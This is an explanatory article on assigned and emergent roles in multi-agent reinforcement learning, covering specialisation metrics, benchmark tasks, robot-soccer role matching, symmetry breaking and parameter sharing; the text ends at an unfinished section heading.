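# Emergent and assigned roles in multi-agent reinforcement learning: scaling and coordination costs

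## Roles in multi-agent learning: the terms and the test tasks

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and reward to act in the same environment. A simple example is a kitchen game in which two cooks share a small room and earn points as a team for every soup they bring to the serving counter. Each soup needs onions in a pot, time to cook and a clean bowl. A designer could program one cook to handle the onions and the other to handle the bowls. The designer could also let both cooks learn by practising, and they might end up with the same split, a different one, or no split, with each making whole soups alone.

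A role is a lasting pattern of behaviour or responsibility that sets one agent apart from its teammates. In a cooking task, the role of onion cook is assigned if an agent takes it because the designer planned it that way, and emergent if the agent settles into it through practice without anyone deciding it. Researchers want to know when dividing the work helps, and how much overhead it adds as the team grows from two members to twenty or more.

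### How agents learn together

A reinforcement learner observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Agents in a team rarely see everything. A soldier in a battle game, for instance, sees only the ground nearby. The term for this is partial observation. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the usual formal model, in which agent $i$ keeps a history $h_i$ of its own observations and actions and draws its next action from a local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The team's joint policy is the product of the local ones:

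$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

In practice, the product means that without messages, no agent can act on something that only a teammate has seen. A cook who cannot see the pot has to rely on the partner behaving predictably, and a settled division of work is one way to make the partner predictable.

A single controller with a view of the whole kitchen would avoid this problem, but the number of joint actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of cooks. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions, and ten cooks have about 60 million. Most researchers therefore use central training with separate execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, including every agent's observations and the true state of the environment. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.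 Amato describes this as by far the most popular form of multi-agent learning, though the term has no formal definition.

Many such teams also use parameter sharing, where all agents run the same neural network with the same weights, so each cook's experience trains both. The cooks can still behave differently, because they observe different things from different positions, and designers often give each agent its own index number as an input. However, *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) argues that a single shared policy would struggle to learn all the tasks in Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin took up to eighteen. If each agent has its own network instead, agents that do similar work must each learn it separately.

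The choice between shared and individual reward matters more for roles than almost any detail of the algorithm. Under shared reward, every agent receives the team's score, so both cooks get the points for a soup even if one of them stood in a corner. Under individual reward, each agent receives only what it earns itself. An agent on shared reward gains nothing by leaving a useful job undone, but it has trouble working out which of its own actions raised the score, and it can collect full reward while idle without ever learning to help. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give this "lazy agent problem" as the reason why simply training agents on the group's reward works badly. With individual reward, a job can be necessary for everybody and earn nothing for whoever does it, so an agent gets more reward by free-riding,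 that is, living off work that others do for the group.

### Four ways to get a role

The simplest way to assign roles is to fix them before the task starts. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams built from language models, calls this static role allocation and finds it widely used for software engineering, where the workflow has a known structure. In a game, fixing a role can mean restricting an agent's actions. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a specialist as an agent whose policy gives zero probability to every action outside a restricted set, and a generalist as one whose policy uses the full set of actions. Fixing roles requires knowing in advance how to divide the task, and Wang and colleagues object that a division based on prior knowledge cannot adapt to an uncertain environment.

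A coordinator can assign roles while the task is running. In the kitchen, the coordinator might be a third program that monitors the pot and sends the onion cook for a bowl when the soup is nearly done. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* describes early language-model versions in which agents recruited collaborators from a pool of candidates to suit the task. These roles still count as assigned because an identifiable decision-maker assigns them, but they can change from minute to minute, and each change requires a message.

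Some algorithms contain a learned role variable, which sits between assigned and emergent roles. In ROMA, the best-known example, a small network reads an agent's current observation and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The algorithm samples a role, a short list of numbers, from that distribution, and a second network converts the role into the weights of the agent's own policy. The designer doesn't define any role, such as "onion cook", but does build in the role variable and add training terms that push it to become meaningful. Later algorithms learn roles differently, and *R3DM* (2025) sorts them into those that tie each role to a subset of the available actions, those that learn sub-tasks and assign agents to them, and those that learn roles by contrasting agents' behaviour.

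In the remaining case, the algorithm has no role variable. The agents have only their observations, their rewards and perhaps an index number, so any division of work has to come out of training. The literature also calls this implicit role differentiation. The term "emergent" covers it under both shared and individual reward, which can mislead readers. Two cooks who split the work because the split raises a shared score are a poor guide to how five agents behave when each waits for another to do the unrewarded job.

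Authors also disagree about which roles count as emergent. ROMA's title uses the phrase "emergent roles", and *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) puts ROMA in that category, along with roles that agents negotiate. For language-model agents, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish role-based from emergent interaction, but the two can overlap, since a team that starts without roles can appoint a coordinator halfway through. Clear definitions matter because the approaches have different training requirements. A role variable adds networks to train and loss terms to tune, while a team without one develops any roles through training alone.

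However a team comes by its roles, it can end up with the wrong ones. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines role allocation failure for assigned and emergent roles alike. Let $M(N)$ be the set of roles that the agents actually fill and $Q(G)$ the set that the goal requires. The allocation fails when

$$Q(G) \nsubseteq M(N)$$

so that at least one required role has nobody in it. The definition in words is wider than the formula, since it also includes roles that too many agents crowd into and roles that fall to an unsuitable agent. A seven-member team with one cleaner and six apple-pickers passes the formula and may still go hungry. Role collapse is the case where a team loses a useful division of work, for example when every agent converges on the same job.

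### Measuring specialisation

Claims about roles need a number for how different the agents are. Specialisation is the degree to which agents do different subtasks, and Mieczkowski and colleagues measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They let a trained team play, sort what each cook does into seven high-level actions such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and turn the counts into shares. With $P_i$ for agent $i$'s shares and $M$ for the average of all agents' shares, the divergence is

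$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_1,\dots,P_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a P_i(a)\,\log_2\frac{P_i(a)}{M(a)}$$

Suppose there are only two jobs, onions and bowls. One cook spends 80% of its actions on onions and 20% on bowls, and the other does the reverse, so their shares are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), with an average of (0.5, 0.5). The inner sum for either cook is $0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28$, so the divergence is also about 0.28. The divergence is 0 for cooks with the same shares and 1 for cooks with disjoint shares, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

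The scale is not linear. An 80/20 split scores just over 0.25, which is lower than intuition suggests, and a pair needs roughly an 89/11 split to reach 0.5. The maximum is 1 only for pairs. Three agents on entirely separate jobs score $\log_2 3$, about 1.58, so comparing teams of different sizes requires dividing by $\log_2 N$ first.

Two cooks who swap jobs halfway through the game have equal shares of each job overall and score 0, even though they specialised at every moment. The score also depends on the choice of categories, because cooks who make whole soups at opposite ends of the kitchen have divided the space but not the actions.

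### The test tasks

Much of the evidence on roles comes from three games. One is Overcooked, the kitchen described above, in the version from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and serve it, and each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. In one layout, Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone, so the floor plan forces them to divide the work. The cooks see the whole kitchen in the original game but only the squares around them in Overcooked v2, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses as a test.

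Cleanup gives each agent a reward of 1 for every apple it collects, and apples grow only while a separate body of water stays clean enough. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so Cleanup tests whether individually rewarded agents will do necessary work without reward. Hughes and colleagues introduced it with five agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of social test games, has a seven-player version. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the game for language-model agents, who must also discover which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste. There too, fewer agents ended up doing the cleaning.

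The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) uses battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and sees only a circle around that unit. The agents share one reward, for damage, kills and victory, and fight units controlled by the game's scripted opponent. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) includes teams of identical units, such as 27 marines against 30, and mixed teams with a medical unit that can heal but cannot attack. The marine battles give clearer evidence about emergent roles, because in a mixed team each unit's type already determines part of its role.

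Each original scenario has the same units and starting positions every time, which is a serious weakness because a team can memorise who does what instead of dividing the work in response to the battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only the clock and their own index number, and on several maps these agents won as often as agents with normal sight. The second version of the benchmark, also called SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random for each battle, and agents with the same restricted sight failed on all of its maps. It remains in use, for instance in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each human-faction unit has a 10% chance of being the healer. If the draws are independent, a team of five has no healer in about 59% of battles, so agents cannot tie a job to an index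 number and must work out their roles from the team they get.

### What "scales better" can mean

A claim that one kind of team scales better than another can be about at least five quantities. The most obvious is how team or per-agent reward changes as agents are added, which depends on what else grows with the team. In a narrow kitchen, a third cook may only block the corridor. In SMACv2's even battles, the enemy grows with the team, and Ellis and colleagues saw no real change in difficulty across 5, 10 and 20 units a side.

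Training data is a separate measure, usually the number of environment steps agents need to reach a given score. Ellis and colleagues stopped every run at 10 million steps. MAPPO, one of the two leading algorithms in their test, still seemed to be improving on several of the larger maps at that point, so the final ranking partly reflects how fast each algorithm learns. For the same reason, a method that lets roles emerge could look worse than one that assigns them, but catch up with more training.

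The total number of parameters grows in proportion to the team size if each agent has its own network, and stays nearly constant if the agents share parameters. Computation can still rise with parameter sharing, because every agent has to run the network. Amato notes that a central critic, the part of some training algorithms that scores the whole team's behaviour, also becomes harder to learn as agents join.

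Coordination cost is the messages, tokens, waiting, computation and extra training that a team needs to fit its members' actions together. The number of messages, or of tokens where the agents are language models, can grow faster than the team. If every agent writes to every other agent once a round, two agents send two messages and ten agents send 90.

Finally, a team may face a size it never trained at. SMACv2 does not test this, because each scenario has the same number of units in training and evaluation. A win rate at 20 units therefore comes from a team that trained with 20. A designer can often extend an assigned split of work to new members, for example by assigning two cooks to the onions instead of one. An experiment is needed to find out whether an emergent split also extends to new members.

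These quantities can support different conclusions about the same team, and none is very informative without a comparison. The right comparison is an assigned-role control, but few experiments include one. This control is a team with given roles and the same budget of steps or tokens as the team whose roles emerge.

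## Assigning roles by design

The designer of a team with assigned roles has to define the roles, give each agent one and decide when the roles change. Robot soccer designers have done this since the 1990s. Much of the best evidence on assigned roles comes from robot soccer matches, because each side has to keep its players spread over the pitch as play moves.

### Splitting the task

The designer first lists the subtasks that the goal requires, then groups them into roles. In the kitchen game, the subtasks are fetching onions, filling the pot, fetching a bowl, plating the soup and serving it. Subtasks that directly follow one another usually belong in the same role, because splitting them creates a handover. If one cook fetches the onions and fills the pot and the other does the rest, the only handover is at the pot. If one cook plated the soup and the other served it, that would add a handover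 and probably leave a cook waiting at the counter.

A list of duties has no effect on a learning agent until the designer builds it into the training. One way to do that is to restrict each role's actions. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, define a role as a subtask together with a policy for carrying it out. Their algorithm works out the roles itself, but the definition fits handwritten roles just as well. Each role $j$ has an action set $A_j$ taken from the full set $A$. The sets may overlap, but together they have to cover everything:

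$$\bigcup_j A_j = A$$

Smaller action sets make the search much shorter. If every role allows only three of the six kitchen actions, ten cooks have 59,049 joint actions instead of about 60 million. The formula ensures that at least one role allows each action, but the agent that needs the action at a given moment may hold a different role. If only the bowl cook may serve and it is stuck behind its partner, training cannot enable another cook to serve the soup.

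The designer can also give each role its own reward. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages that specifies which events lead to the next stage and which steps earn a reward. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits the team's machine into one machine per agent, and a program can check in advance whether the parts add up to the whole task. On three small test tasks, agents trained this way found a successful team policy about ten times faster than a central learner and did much better than agents learning independently. The other learners did not have the designer's knowledge of the task, so the comparison shows how much that knowledge helped.

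This saving shrinks when agents depend heavily on one another. The onion cook's machine, for example, has to track whether the partner has emptied the pot. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024), each agent's machine can then become almost as large as the team's machine, which grows steeply with the number of agents.

A weaker method is to give each agent its role as an extra input without changing its actions or reward. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, tried this in three-against-three StarCraft battles with a damage dealer, a front-line fighter and a healer. Teams using plain neural networks won 48.0% of battles with role labels and 46.4% without, a gap much smaller than the variation between training runs. Each role already had its own network, so an agent's own label added no information, though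 labels for its teammates could have helped.

Labels seemed to matter more in a network with attention, a mechanism that weighs the information about each teammate separately. Teams using this network won 79.4% of battles with labels and 65.4% without. However, the version without labels also used one network for all roles, so labels may not explain the whole gap. Hong had expected the damage dealer to attend mainly to the healer, and it did in four of five runs. After Hong removed one component of the network, the damage dealer attended mainly to the front-line fighter in four of five runs. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to behaviour, but this is some evidence that agents can use a label differently from how the designer intended.

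### Matching agents to roles

If the agents are interchangeable, deciding who takes which role is an optimisation problem. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of putting robot $i$ in role $j$, such as the distance it has to run, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if robot $i$ takes role $j$ and 0 otherwise. The best matching minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

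The two conditions give every role one robot and every robot one role. Suppose there are two robots and two posts, with these costs:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 2 |
| Robot B | 2 | 9 |

The obvious greedy method, which repeatedly picks the lowest-cost pair and removes that robot and post, can miss the lowest total cost. Here it sends A to post 1 at a cost of 1, which leaves B with post 2 at a cost of 9, for a total of 10. Sending A to post 2 and B to post 1 gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

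The standard exact method is the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It starts by subtracting the smallest cost in each row from that row, so A's costs become 0 and 1 and B's become 0 and 7. Both robots prefer post 1. It then subtracts the smallest cost in the second column, 1, from that column, which leaves A with 0 and 0 and B with 0 and 6. A can now take post 2 and B post 1, both at a reduced cost of zero.

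The subtractions add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Every matching uses one entry from each row and one from each column, so the subtractions lowered its total cost by exactly 4. None of the remaining costs is negative, so every matching originally had a cost of at least 4. Larger tables may need more rounds of adjustment before a full set of zeros appears.

There are $n!$ ways to match $n$ robots to $n$ tasks, or about 3.6 million for ten robots. The Hungarian method finds the best matching in time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the team multiplies the work by about eight. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, used it to match 300 robots to 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz processor.

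Even so, most of the teams that Gerkey and Matarić (2004) reviewed in *On Role Allocation in RoboCup*, a paper on the main robot soccer competition, used greedy matching. When the aim is to maximise a total benefit, greedy matching always achieves at least half of the best total. It has no such guarantee when the aim is to minimise a total cost. If B's cost for post 2 were 900, greedy matching would total 901, and the best matching would still total 4.

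Gerkey and Matarić left open whether exact matching would make a team play better. MacAlpine, Price and Stone (2015), in *SCRAM*, tested this with matchings that minimise the longest run any player has to make, because a formation isn't ready until its last player arrives. With ten agents and ten targets placed at random on a grid, greedy matching made the average agent travel only 11% further than the matching with the shortest total distance, but its longest run was nearly 80% longer than necessary. Greedy matching has the same flaw in the small example, where robot B has to run 9.

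MacAlpine and colleagues then played 1,000 simulated soccer games per version against each of several strong teams. Against Apollo3D, their team won by an average of 0.71 goals a game with the new matching, compared with 0.60 when each player's shirt number fixed its role and 0.53 with greedy matching. The order was the same against FC Portugal, and the standard errors were about 0.03. In these games, greedy reassignment was worse than never reassigning roles. A greedy version that filled the most attacking positions first recovered most of the loss, with a margin of 0.67 against Apollo3D.

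The formula assumes that one robot fills each role and that a robot's value in a role doesn't depend on what its teammates do. Gerkey and Matarić say the second assumption rarely, if ever, holds. The first fails when two defenders have to block one attacker together. The designer then has to compare groups of robots, a strongly NP-hard problem, so no known exact method has a running time that grows only as a power of the team size.

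When tasks arrive one at a time and robots cannot swap jobs once they have started, giving each new task to the best free robot can achieve as little as a third of the value possible with hindsight. No rule can guarantee more than a third without some forecast of future tasks.

### When roles change

Soccer teams usually recompute the matching about ten times a second, because the costs change as players move. This can cause role oscillation. If two robots are almost equally far from the ball, a few centimetres of measurement error can make them swap roles and swap back a moment later, so that neither reaches the ball. Gerkey and Matarić attribute the problem to the cost table leaving out the time it takes to switch roles. Some teams therefore give a bonus to the robot that already holds a role. With a bonus of half a metre, a robot 5.1 metres from the ball keeps its role when a teammate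 is 4.9 metres away, and loses it when the teammate gets to 4.5. If the bonus is too large, players stay in roles that no longer suit them. McMillen and Veloso (2006) also designed their role assignment for four-legged soccer robots to resist oscillation.

The choice of matching can also help keep roles stable. One of MacAlpine and colleagues' methods minimises the longest run, then the second longest, and so on. They proved that its matching does not change while the robots run straight towards fixed targets at equal speed. In a real game the targets move with the ball, so a bonus is still needed.

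### Formations agreed before the match

*Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) showed that assigned roles need very little communication. In its simulated league, a separate program controlled each of the 22 players. Negotiating over roles would have been impractical because both teams shared one unreliable channel and a player could hear at most one message every 200 milliseconds.

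Their solution was a "locker-room agreement", a set of rules that every player stores before the match. It contains several formations, each with one role per player, and each role has a home position and an area in which the player may roam. It also lists the conditions for changing formation. The team started with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it was losing by at least as many goals as there were minutes left, it moved to three defenders, three midfielders and four forwards. If it was winning by that margin, it moved to eight defenders and two midfielders. Every player could track the score and the clock, so the whole team could switch at the same moment without sending messages.

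Players could also swap positions within a formation. The agreement ranked the positions by importance, and a player moved only to a more important one, unless it had already left its position to chase the ball.

Stone and Veloso also tested formation changes that one player decided on and announced once. The whole team took 1.3 seconds on average to switch when a midfielder made the announcement, and 3.4 seconds when the goalkeeper did, whom fewer than half the players could hear. The slowest change took 23.8 seconds. Players repeated the current formation and when it was adopted in their other messages, so those who missed the announcement caught up later.

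The main experiment matched a team with flexible positions and rehearsed set plays, such as corner kicks, against a team with rigid positions and no set plays. The players' other behaviours were identical. The first team won 34 of 38 games, drew 3 and scored 223 goals to 82. It won 26 games and lost 6 with flexible positions alone, and won 28 and lost 5 with set plays alone. Both teams had assigned roles, so the result shows the value of letting assigned roles change, but not how emergent roles would have performed.

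Current teams still work in much the same way. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of humanoid robots that won every soccer event it entered in 2026 and also played eleven-a-side demonstration matches. The designers write the tactics, and the robots vote on which one to use. Each robot then works out the matching for the whole team by itself, using the positions that the players last broadcast. It uses its own last broadcast position too, even though it has a fresher estimate, because otherwise the robots' cost tables would differ and two robots might run to the same place.

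B-Human also separates a player's position from the temporary job of playing the ball. In the team's older system, when a player went after the ball, a teammate took over its position. Now the player keeps its place in the formation, which spreads the team out and makes passing more useful. It is unclear how much these rules contributed to the team's winning record, because B-Human also credits faster walking and better kicking.

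### What design costs

The usual objection to assigned roles is that they require prior knowledge. *Effective and Stable Role-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration by Structural Information Principles* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2023) says that this knowledge, such as a separate reward for each subtask, is unavailable in practice. *CORD* (2025) adds that predefined roles generalise poorly. Both papers propose algorithms that learn roles, so they have a reason to stress these drawbacks, which they present more as motivation than as measured results. Language-model teams provide some direct evidence. In *ExRole* (2026), roles derived from records of earlier teamwork outperformed manually written ones.

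Assigning roles by design can move part of the trial and error from the agents to the designers. To choose among six formations, Stone and Veloso played each against every other for 24 ten-minute games, a total of 60 hours of simulated soccer. The most defensive formation scored the largest share of the goals in its games, 62%, but few goals in total, so they saved it for protecting a lead.

Some rules also turn out not to suit the game. Before playing AT-Humboldt, the strongest team at the 1997 competition, Stone and Veloso changed their agreement so that their team would start defensively. They kept the old rule that switched the team to the attacking formation if it was losing near the end, which it was. The team lost 6–0, and Stone and Veloso thought the score might have been closer without the switch. The bigger problem was that AT-Humboldt's players could kick much harder, and no division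 of roles could make up for that.

A new team size can also mean more design work. B-Human has one set of tactics for up to five players and another for up to eleven. Its old matching program checked every possible matching, which was fine for six field players, who have 720. With ten, it took about 150 milliseconds per run on a desktop computer, too slow for robots that make decisions 60 times a second. The designers had to replace it with a version of the Hungarian method that takes less than a millisecond.

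Finally, if a single coordinator does all the matching, the rest of the team has to wait for it and gets no new roles if it fails. B-Human avoids this by having every robot compute the same assignment, and Chopra, Notarstefano and colleagues (2018), in *A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method for Multi-Robot Assignment*, split the calculation among robots that exchange messages directly. Both approaches still require the robots to share information.

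### The designer's case

The strongest argument for assigned roles is that they make a team's behavior predictable. If there are enough agents, a matching is guaranteed to fill every required role, so a necessary job cannot go undone because every agent preferred another one. Each B-Human tactic lists which positions to leave empty when the team is short of players. If the goalkeeper is off the field, the team leaves the goal unguarded. Anyone who reads the rules can predict this, whether or not it is a good choice.

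Gerkey and Matarić make a broader version of this argument, saying that emergent cooperation is difficult, if not impossible, to predict and that deliberate cooperation usually suits the jobs people want robots to do. This is their judgement, and they note that robots have pushed boxes together using both approaches. A more concrete advantage of assigned roles is that people can inspect and edit them. Stone and Veloso could change how their team opened a match by editing the agreement between games, whereas a team that learned its roles might need more training.

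Assigned roles also spare agents from discovering how to divide the work. *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses a hunting game in which some agents have to guard camps while others chase prey. If a prey animal enters a camp, the game ends with a penalty, and one animal can get there in three steps. Nguyen and colleagues note that the right plan seems obvious to a person. Yet with eight agents and three camps, QMIX, a standard algorithm that trains a team on its shared reward, settled on a worse strategy. Their own method found the good one after practice with a smaller team and 50 demonstrations. They did not test a team with handwritten roles, so the experiment shows how hard the division of work was to discover, but not how well a designer's version would have performed.

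## How identical learners come to act differently

A designer or coordinator can make agents act differently by assigning them different roles. Without assigned roles, identical agents need some other way to become different. For example, if two cooks see the same kitchen and run the same network, and that network has one fixed response to each view, both reach for an onion and neither fetches the bowl.

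Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace this problem to distributed computing, where Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic procedure can break the symmetry between identical processors without names. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical language-model agents also chose the same target when they acted only on what they all saw. To split up, agents need a difference in their weights, inputs, memories or random draws.

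### Splitting up by chance

If the shared policy picks actions at random, the cooks will sometimes differ. Suppose $N$ identical agents face $N$ jobs, and each agent picks job $j$ with probability $p_j$. Because they share a policy, these probabilities are the same for every agent, and the chance that the team fills every job is

$$N!\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N \;\le\; \frac{N!}{N^N}$$

The factor $N!$ is the number of ways to assign the jobs, and the product of the probabilities is largest when every $p_j$ equals $1/N$. The best possible chance of filling every job is therefore 50% for two agents, 9.4% for four and 0.24% for eight, and more training cannot raise it.

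Agents with a memory can redraw their jobs until each has a different one, if they can see whether a draw succeeded. This takes two attempts on average for two agents, about 11 for four and 416 for eight. It takes far fewer if an agent that is alone on a job keeps it. Once all the jobs are different, each agent remembers its own, and a shared network can use that memory to maintain the split.

### The exponential gap

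Sharing a policy hurts the team more in some games. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which an even number of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise earns nothing. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time, because each half can learn its own action.

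Now let all the agents share one policy that chooses 0 with probability $\theta$. For the first half to choose 0 and the second half to choose 1, $n/2$ agents must choose 0 and $n/2$ must choose 1, which happens with probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$. The reverse is equally likely, so the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = 2\,[\theta(1-\theta)]^{n/2}$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is never larger than 1/4, its value at $\theta = 1/2$. The best a shared policy can do is therefore

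$$J^*_{\text{share}} = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

This is 1/8 of the best reward for four agents and 1/512 for ten. Each extra pair of agents divides it by four.

Zhong and colleagues present the game as an extreme case, and the gap is so large largely because the reward depends on which agents are in which half. If any even split counted, random choice would succeed 37.5% of the time with four agents and 24.6% with ten, a far slower decline. In a kitchen, it doesn't usually matter which of two identical cooks holds the bowl, so $2/2^n$ is better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

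The gap is even wider under a stricter rule. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with two groups of $N$ agents, where the team earns a reward only if every agent picks the action with its own number. A shared policy can then reach at most $(1/N)^{2N}$ of the best reward, or 1/65,536 for two groups of four.

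Yu and colleagues propose action masks, which block the actions that don't belong to an agent's group, and say that the masks close the gap. The masks let the two groups behave differently, but members of the same group still share a policy and a mask, so they cannot each pick a different number unless something else tells them apart.

### Separate networks and identity inputs

The most direct way to make identical learners act differently is to give each agent its own network. The networks start from different random weights, so the agents already differ before training. This requires more weights in total, and the agents no longer learn from each other's experience.

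Agents with separate networks can learn much less when rewards are rare. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, tested robots in a warehouse game that rewards only the delivery of a requested shelf of the right colour. Eight robots with separate networks scored 0.28, while robots that shared one network and received their index numbers as an input scored 10.35. In another task with 200 agents, the researchers could not run separate networks.

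Adding an index number to each agent's input takes far fewer resources. The index is usually a list of zeros with a 1 in the agent's position. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, agents that share a network receive an index so that they can develop different roles.

In principle, the label is enough. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof. Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for agent $i$, and define a single policy that reads the label $i$ and then does whatever $\pi_i$ would do:

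$$\pi\big(a \mid (o, i)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid o)$$

This one policy reproduces the behaviour of every agent. Terry and colleagues prove only that such a policy exists, although they describe their result as a guarantee of convergence to optimal policies. Experiments suggest that training often doesn't find it.

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares the options in a simple repeated game. Each of $n$ agents picks one of $n$ actions and receives $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of agents that picked that action. Agents that pick the same action earn 1 in total, so the team's average reward is the fraction of actions that at least one agent picked. Before each choice, all agents see what everyone picked in the previous round.

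Without labels, a shared policy cannot beat random choice here. Random choice fills, on average, a fraction $1-(1-1/n)^n$ of the actions. For two agents this is 0.75, a limit that Tessera and colleagues prove directly. The table shows the average rewards they report after training, with the score for random choice calculated from the formula.

| Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identity | Random choice |
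|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The shared network without labels scored $1/n$ at every team size, which means that all the agents chose the same action. This was much worse than choosing at random. Labels helped only a little, and 16 agents with labels covered about two of the 16 actions.

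Separate networks clearly did better than shared ones, but with 16 agents they scored the same as random choice (last column), so they avoided the pile-up without learning to divide the actions. Training lasted only 10,000 steps, and a longer run might have given better results.

Separate networks do badly when the agents should all act alike. Tessera and colleagues also ran a game that gives the highest reward when all agents pick the same action. With 16 agents, the shared network scored a perfect 1.00, the shared network with labels scored 0.55, and separate networks scored 0.07.

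### Why a label is often not enough

Christianos and colleagues had already found the weakness of labels in a game where each agent has to move to the landmark of its own colour but cannot see any agent's colour. In the harder version, each colour group also has its own kind of observation. They kept the team at ten agents and increased the number of colours from one to eight. The performance of a shared network with labels fell sharply at only three colours.

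Christianos and colleagues tested whether the network was too small to hold several behaviours by adding about 18,000 weights for each colour. The larger network still failed to learn the task, and they concluded that the agents were interfering with one another's learning.

Sharing a network lowers scores more on some tasks than on others. With 15 agents and three colours, the best score was −221 with a shared network and labels and −190 with separate networks, where closer to zero is better. In the harder version, the shared network scored −293 and the separate networks scored −188. With 30 agents and five colours, the harder version gave −948 for the shared network and −398 for the separate networks.

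The colours also fix each agent's job in advance, so the experiment shows how hard it is for one network to learn several assigned jobs. It does not test whether agents can work out who should do which job, as two identical cooks must.

Tessera and colleagues looked for the interference directly. Each agent's experience pushes the shared weights in some direction, called its gradient. If two agents' gradients point in opposite directions, each one's learning undoes some of the other's. In the game of picking different actions, the labeled agents' gradients conflicted in this way.

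Tessera and colleagues then removed the observations, leaving the label as the only input. The conflict almost disappeared, and the agents did better at every team size. In a one-shot version of the game, where there is nothing to observe, a shared network with labels stayed close to the best possible reward with up to 32 agents. This suggests that the problem comes from mixing the label with the observation in the same layers. If two agents see the same thing but need different actions, their training updates push the weights that process the observation in different directions.

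Most tasks require agents to observe something, so throwing the observations away is no solution. Tessera and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It reads only a code for the agent's identity, $e^i$, and produces that agent's own policy weights:

$$\theta^i = h_\psi(e^i)$$

The policy with weights $\theta^i$ then takes the observation as input, so no layer receives both the label and the observation. ROMA generates weights in a similar way, but from a sampled role instead of a fixed identity.

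The method worked well where agents need to differ. In a task where four agents must collect different pieces of food, it performed as well as separate networks, while a shared network with labels performed poorly, even when enlarged to the same number of weights. When Tessera and colleagues also fed the observation into the hypernetwork, performance fell, which supports their explanation.

Across 22 scenarios with 2 to 30 agents, the hypernetwork was generally competitive with the alternatives. On StarCraft-style battles, where agents do well by behaving similarly, it performed about as well as ordinary sharing.

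The main drawback of a hypernetwork is that it needs more weights than separate networks do when the team is small. Its size stays almost constant as the team grows from 4 to 1,024 agents. Its speed and memory use fall between those of a single shared network and those of separate networks.

### Sharing weights only among similar agents

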